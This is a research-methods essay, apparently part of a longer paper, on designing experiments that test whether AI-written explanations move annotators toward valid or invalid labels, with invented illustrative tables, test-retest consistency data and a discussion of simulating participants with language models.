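Researchers have to test whether an equally convincing case for an invalid label would also have changed people's answers. They can do this by showing some people such a case and comparing them with people who see a case for a valid label. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues had annotators commit to a frame first but had no comparison groups, which this design adds. Most of its parts come from earlier studies, but none of those studies combined them.

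### Building the comparison

Suppose judges have already decided that the article about the GPS device supports the moral and legal frames but not "cultural identity". Each reader picks a main frame for the article, and the experiment keeps only those who pick the moral one. This excludes people who already agreed with the advice, as in the study by Schemmer and colleagues. Researchers then randomly assign the remaining readers to five groups.

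One group answers the question again without seeing an explanation. Some of these readers will change their answer, perhaps because they read more carefully the second time or because they found the choice close to begin with. Without this group, researchers would attribute such changes to the explanation. Schaekermann and colleagues included a small group like this in their study of discussion.

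Two groups see a suggested frame without reasons, one the legal frame and the other cultural identity. People may adopt a bare suggestion because they trust its source or because it reminds them that the option exists, as may have happened with GPT-4's labels in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. The last two groups see the same suggestions with explanations. Comparing each label with and without its explanation shows what the reasons add. Comparing that effect for the valid and invalid frames shows whether it depends on the article supporting the frame.

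The experiment on deceptive explanations comes closest to this design, because it tested right and wrong verdicts both with and without explanations. But the procedure in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), had no group that answered again without seeing a verdict. The experiment therefore can't show how many ratings would have changed anyway. It also used statements that were either true or false, so no participant could move from one valid answer to another.

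When several labels may be valid, the judges have to decide which labels to accept before anyone writes an explanation. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, where two education experts labeled difficult excerpts from tutoring sessions without seeing the models' predictions or the label that had led to each excerpt's selection.

The explanations for valid and invalid labels also need a similar style, or people might follow one kind more often because it is longer or easier to read. Danry and colleagues compared their honest and deceptive explanations on word count, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, and found no significant differences. But these measures don't capture how fluent or convincing a text seems.

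Researchers could ask a separate group of people to rate the explanations without seeing the article. These raters can judge whether an explanation reads well and sounds convincing, but not whether it fits the article. If two explanations get similar ratings but lead readers to change their labels at different rates, the difference probably comes from readers comparing the explanations with the article. Matching explanations on ratings from people who had read the article would be a mistake, because those raters would mark down an explanation that misdescribed it. The matching could then remove the flaws that careful readers are supposed to notice.

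Readers should also believe that every suggestion comes from the same source. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) told all participants that the answers and explanations came from AI, even when people had written them, so that attitudes toward AI would not distort the comparison. If one model writes all the explanations, researchers can keep the source constant for readers without deceiving them.

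### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the share of readers who started with the moral frame and moved to each of the other two frames.

| What readers saw | Moved to the legal frame (valid) | Moved to cultural identity (invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| The question again | 6% | 6% |
| A suggested label | 14% | 8% |
| A suggested label with an explanation | 34% | 22% |

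The top row describes a single group, in which 6% moved to each frame. The equal figures keep the arithmetic simple. In a real experiment, more people would probably move to the valid frame, and researchers would need a separate baseline for each frame.

A study with no comparison groups would have found only that 34% of readers adopted the model's frame. The table shows that 6% would have moved without a suggestion and that the bare label accounts for another 8 percentage points. The explanation adds the remaining 20. But an explanation for a frame that the article doesn't support adds 14 points, from 8% to 22%. The part of the effect that depends on validity is therefore

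(34 − 14) − (22 − 8) = 6 percentage points.

So 14 of the 20 points are no larger than the shift a fluent argument produced toward an invalid frame. If the explanation for cultural identity had moved only 10% of readers, the same calculation would have given 18 points, which would be good evidence that readers were checking the explanations against the article.

Even the 6 points may not mean that explanations improved anyone's judgment, because a gap in percentage points can widen when both rates rise from a low level. Discrimination, *d'*, barely changes in this example, from 0.32 with the label alone to 0.36 with an explanation, and the odds of moving rise by about the same factor, 3.2, for both frames. By these measures, the explanations mostly made readers more willing to accept a suggestion. Researchers should therefore choose a measure before they collect the data.

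### Why no single revision can be classified

A reader who moves to the legal frame has seen only the explanation for that frame, so nobody can observe what the same reader would have done with the explanation for cultural identity. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so researchers can estimate how many readers would follow each explanation, but not how many would follow both.

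They can still work out limits. Of every 100 readers, 34 would follow the explanation for the legal frame and 22 would follow the invalid one for cultural identity. The number who would follow either one, depending on which they saw, can't be more than 22, because only 22 would follow the invalid explanation. It can be as low as zero, because 34 and 22 add up to less than 100, so the two groups need not overlap. So between 0% and about 65% (22 of 34) of the readers who move to the legal frame would also have followed the invalid explanation.

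The next table shows three ways of dividing up 100 readers that would all produce the same results.

| Overlap between the two sets | Would follow either | Only the legal frame | Only cultural identity | Neither | Share of legal revisions that would also have gone to the invalid frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34 | 22 | 44 | 0% |
| As expected by chance | 7.5 | 26.5 | 14.5 | 51.5 | 22% |
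| As large as possible | 22 | 12 | 0 | 66 | 65% |

The share is exactly 65% only if everyone who would follow the invalid explanation would also follow the valid one. That is plausible if some people accept almost any well-written argument. But it would be false for a reader who had already rejected the legal frame but found the argument for cultural identity appealing because they had never thought about it before.

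The minimum overlap is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100%. If 70% followed the valid explanation and 50% followed the invalid one, at least 20% would follow both, which is 29% of those who moved to the valid label.

In the main example, at least 12 of the 34 readers would have resisted the argument for cultural identity. This doesn't show that their revisions were legitimate, because 14 in 100 readers move to the legal frame when they see the label alone, and all 12 could be among them. So the experiment can't show that even one reader changed frames because the explanation pointed to something in the article.

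Researchers could give each person valid suggestions for some articles and invalid suggestions for others, rather than showing them both explanations for the same article, where the first would affect how they read the second. If mostly the same people follow both kinds of suggestion, a large overlap becomes more likely. This would reveal people's general habits, but not the cause of any particular revision.

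### How often people change labels unprompted

The group that only answers again matters because people often disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. This table shows how often the two sets of labels matched.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
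|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one text make another true, false or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People changed about a quarter of their labels although nobody had tried to persuade them. They agreed with their own earlier labels only 7.5 percentage points more often than with other people's. Each person's consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless workers can't account for the result. However, the results come from only 16 people, and Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Easier items would probably produce fewer changes.

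The 26% is not directly comparable with the 6% in the invented example, which covers only moves to one particular frame, by readers who answer again soon after their first attempt, while they still remember it. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one covering intervals from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. Both found that people answered less consistently as the interval grew, so all five groups should wait equally long before answering again.

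Other studies found similar rates of change. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labeled examples of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. When the same examples came up again without warning, one annotator kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so the "annoying" total fell by only one. Researchers who compare only the totals before and after an explanation would miss changes like these.

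Ratings on a scale can shift less. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated pairs of responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The baseline therefore has to come from the same task as the experiment.

Repeating a task can also increase agreement between people. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time and agreed much more closely than before. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.678, higher than that between either annotator's own first and second scores. If the annotators had read a model's explanations between rounds, researchers might have credited the explanations. Scores changed most for the texts on which the annotators had originally disagreed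 most, so researchers who select disputed items for an experiment should expect many changes in every group.

Some unprompted changes reflect learning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a period of practice. Agreement between their earlier and later labels was 0.514 for experts and 0.394 for non-experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to the paper, perfect agreement would mean nobody had become more competent. The comparison groups should label the same number of items so that everyone gets the same practice.

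Researchers rarely collect this information. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language technology research. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported measuring it. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) collected repeat judgments and checked whether people reconsidered after seeing a model's suggestions. But the repeat judgments were scores for sections of research papers, while the suggestions were about which four citations were most important, so the repeat judgments can't serve as a baseline for the suggestions' effect.

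Consistency can't replace direct judgments of which labels are valid. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped it would also help identify valid disagreement. If people disagree with each other but each gives the same label twice, they probably hold different views. If they also disagree with themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult. Two researchers sorted the items into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous, though they often disagreed about which category an item belonged in. The three categories did not differ significantly in how much people agreed with each other or with themselves (p = 0.26).

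### Asking for more than one label

A form that allows only one frame can't record a second answer, so researchers could ask readers both which frame is best and which frames are acceptable. Suppose a reader starts with only the moral frame. After reading the explanation, they might choose the legal frame as best but still accept the moral one, or they might keep the moral frame as best and add the legal one as acceptable. In the second case, the reader has noticed another valid answer, but the usual form would record no change.

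Asking about each label separately is better than letting people tick as many as they like. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) analyzed the labels that Jiang and colleagues collected. Annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one in 83% of responses. Most of the variation was between people who each gave a clear answer, which suggests that an explanation could often show someone a reading they had not considered. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators accept or reject each label with its explanation, and the same yes-or-no format would work here without the explanations.

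The scoring must also allow for several labels. In the study by He and colleagues, the experts agreed on more than one label for 6.1% of 4,032 excerpts, but the evaluation used only the label they had recorded first. A prediction that matched another label they had endorsed counted as wrong.

Accepting more labels isn't always an improvement, since a persuaded reader might add cultural identity to their list even though the article doesn't support it. Researchers should compare how often readers add the valid label after each explanation with how often they add the invalid one, as they do for changes to the best label. Asking about every label at the start may also prompt people to think of alternatives they would otherwise have learned from the explanation. To measure this effect, researchers could ask only a random half of the participants for their acceptable labels before the suggestion.

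### Arguing in both directions

Readers might move to the legal frame because it suits the article better than the moral one. To test this, researchers can also show an explanation for the moral frame to readers who started with the legal frame. Palta and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for and against the same answers, and Costello and colleagues had models argue for and against conspiracy theories, but in this experiment both arguments would support valid labels.

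Suppose 100 readers start with each frame. After reading the opposing explanation, 34 move from moral to legal and 30 move from legal to moral. These 64 revisions only change the totals to 96 moral and 104 legal, so the explanations changed many answers, but readers as a group did not clearly favor either frame.

This result could mean that readers gave in to whichever argument they saw, or that each group noticed a valid frame it had missed. The question about acceptable labels helps distinguish these possibilities. Readers who noticed a second answer should usually accept both frames afterward, whichever they started with. Readers who gave in might reject their first choice, but a reader could also reject it for a good reason, such as learning from the explanation that they had misread the frame's definition.

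### Checking later and asking why

Researchers can ask all five groups to label the article again two weeks later, without suggestions or explanations. Readers who moved to the legal frame because of the passage on encryption can find that passage again, while those who were swayed by confident wording or agreed to be polite may return to the moral frame. However, persuasion can last and people can forget good reasons, so whether a change lasts doesn't prove whether it was legitimate. Researchers also have to compare the changes with those in the group that never saw a suggestion, since many labels change in two weeks anyway.

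Some participants will not come back. Of the 30 people who began the first task in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, only 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. If people who regretted following the model were more likely to drop out, its influence would appear to last longer than it did.

Participants can also write why they changed or kept their label. People who don't know which group each comment came from would then sort the comments, for example by whether they cite a detail in the article, defer to the model or give no reason. If the sorters knew the group, they might read more insight into comments about valid labels. A comment can reveal its group by quoting the explanation, so someone else should first remove references to the model. At least two people should sort the comments independently, because even trained researchers may disagree about why a label varies.

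Asking readers to mark the passages that support their answer before and after the suggestion would also help. A newly marked passage about encryption would suggest that the explanation drew attention to it. But an unchanged selection would not show that the reader was persuaded, because a person can interpret the same passage differently without having read an explanation. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports that one reader who annotated the same myths months apart divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently.

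### What could still go wrong

The judges may be wrong about which labels are valid. Suppose one in five of the labels they call invalid is actually valid, and that people respond to it as they do to other valid labels. The true difference in the example would then be 7.5 points rather than the measured 6, because the mistakes make the two kinds of label look more alike. Researchers should publish how much the judges disagreed, analyze disputed labels separately and check whether the conclusion changes when they reclassify them.

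The arguments for invalid labels may also be weaker, and Ajwani and colleagues found some of these labels almost impossible to defend. An experiment that requires equally convincing explanations will therefore have to leave out the most absurd labels, and its results will apply only to invalid labels that a model can make sound reasonable. Two explanations with the same average rating may still not be equally convincing to every reader. Using several explanations for each label, preferably from different models, would make the result depend less on one unusually good or bad text.

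Some participants may change their answer because they think the researchers want them to. The group that answers again controls for the pressure of being asked the same question twice, but not for the pressure of seeing a detailed recommendation. That second pressure should affect valid and invalid suggestions about equally, so it would inflate the 20-point and 14-point effects more than the difference between them. Every group should also see the same wording and the same default answer. Danry and colleagues set the second slider to the participant's earlier rating, which made it easiest to leave the rating unchanged.

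The 6-point difference between valid and invalid labels matters most and is the hardest to detect. With the invented rates, researchers would need about 1,300 readers in each of the four groups that see suggestions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. About 70 readers per group would give them the same chance of detecting the explanation's 20-point effect on moves to the legal frame. These figures assume the usual 5% significance threshold and one revision opportunity per reader. Only readers who begin with the moral frame count, so the researchers would have to recruit many more.

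The experiment would need fewer people if each one labeled many articles. Danry and colleagues collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people this way. But 20 judgments from one person provide less information than one judgment from each of 20 people, because someone who trusts the model on one item will probably trust it on others. The experiment also needs many different articles, because even thousands of readers of the GPS article could provide a precise answer only about that article and its explanations, not about explanations in general.

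### Can language models stand in for participants?

Using language models as simulated participants would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether models respond to arguments as people do. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that changed their view. Each pair contained one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged, in that role, whether each reply had changed their view.

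The models were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their agreement with the posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 did best. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so combining several of them would not remove their shared errors.

Some of these errors may come from the data or the task rather than the models. A reply might have persuaded a poster who didn't mark it, and it is hard to predict how one stranger will react to an argument. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to make the same predictions, so it is unclear how much better a person would have done.

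The models' acceptance rates are a more serious problem for this experiment. Half of the replies had actually changed the poster's view. According to the published error rates, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of all replies when it played the poster, but only about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer. A researcher could therefore get a high or low revision rate by changing the instructions.

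Subtracting one group's rate from another's would remove this bias only if it were the same for every kind of explanation, which seems unlikely. Replies that introduced new content persuaded people on the forum more often, while models favored replies worded similarly to the original post. A simulated reader might therefore give too little weight to the overlooked details that lead people to reconsider legitimately. The baseline could also be wrong. In *From Citations to Contributions*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its own judgments more consistently than human annotators did, so a simulated group that only answered again might change its labels too rarely.

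The revision rates have to come from people, but models can still help researchers prepare the experiment. Before participants see any materials, models can try out the instructions and flag explanations that contradict themselves or argue for the wrong label, like GPT-4o's argument about the mall.
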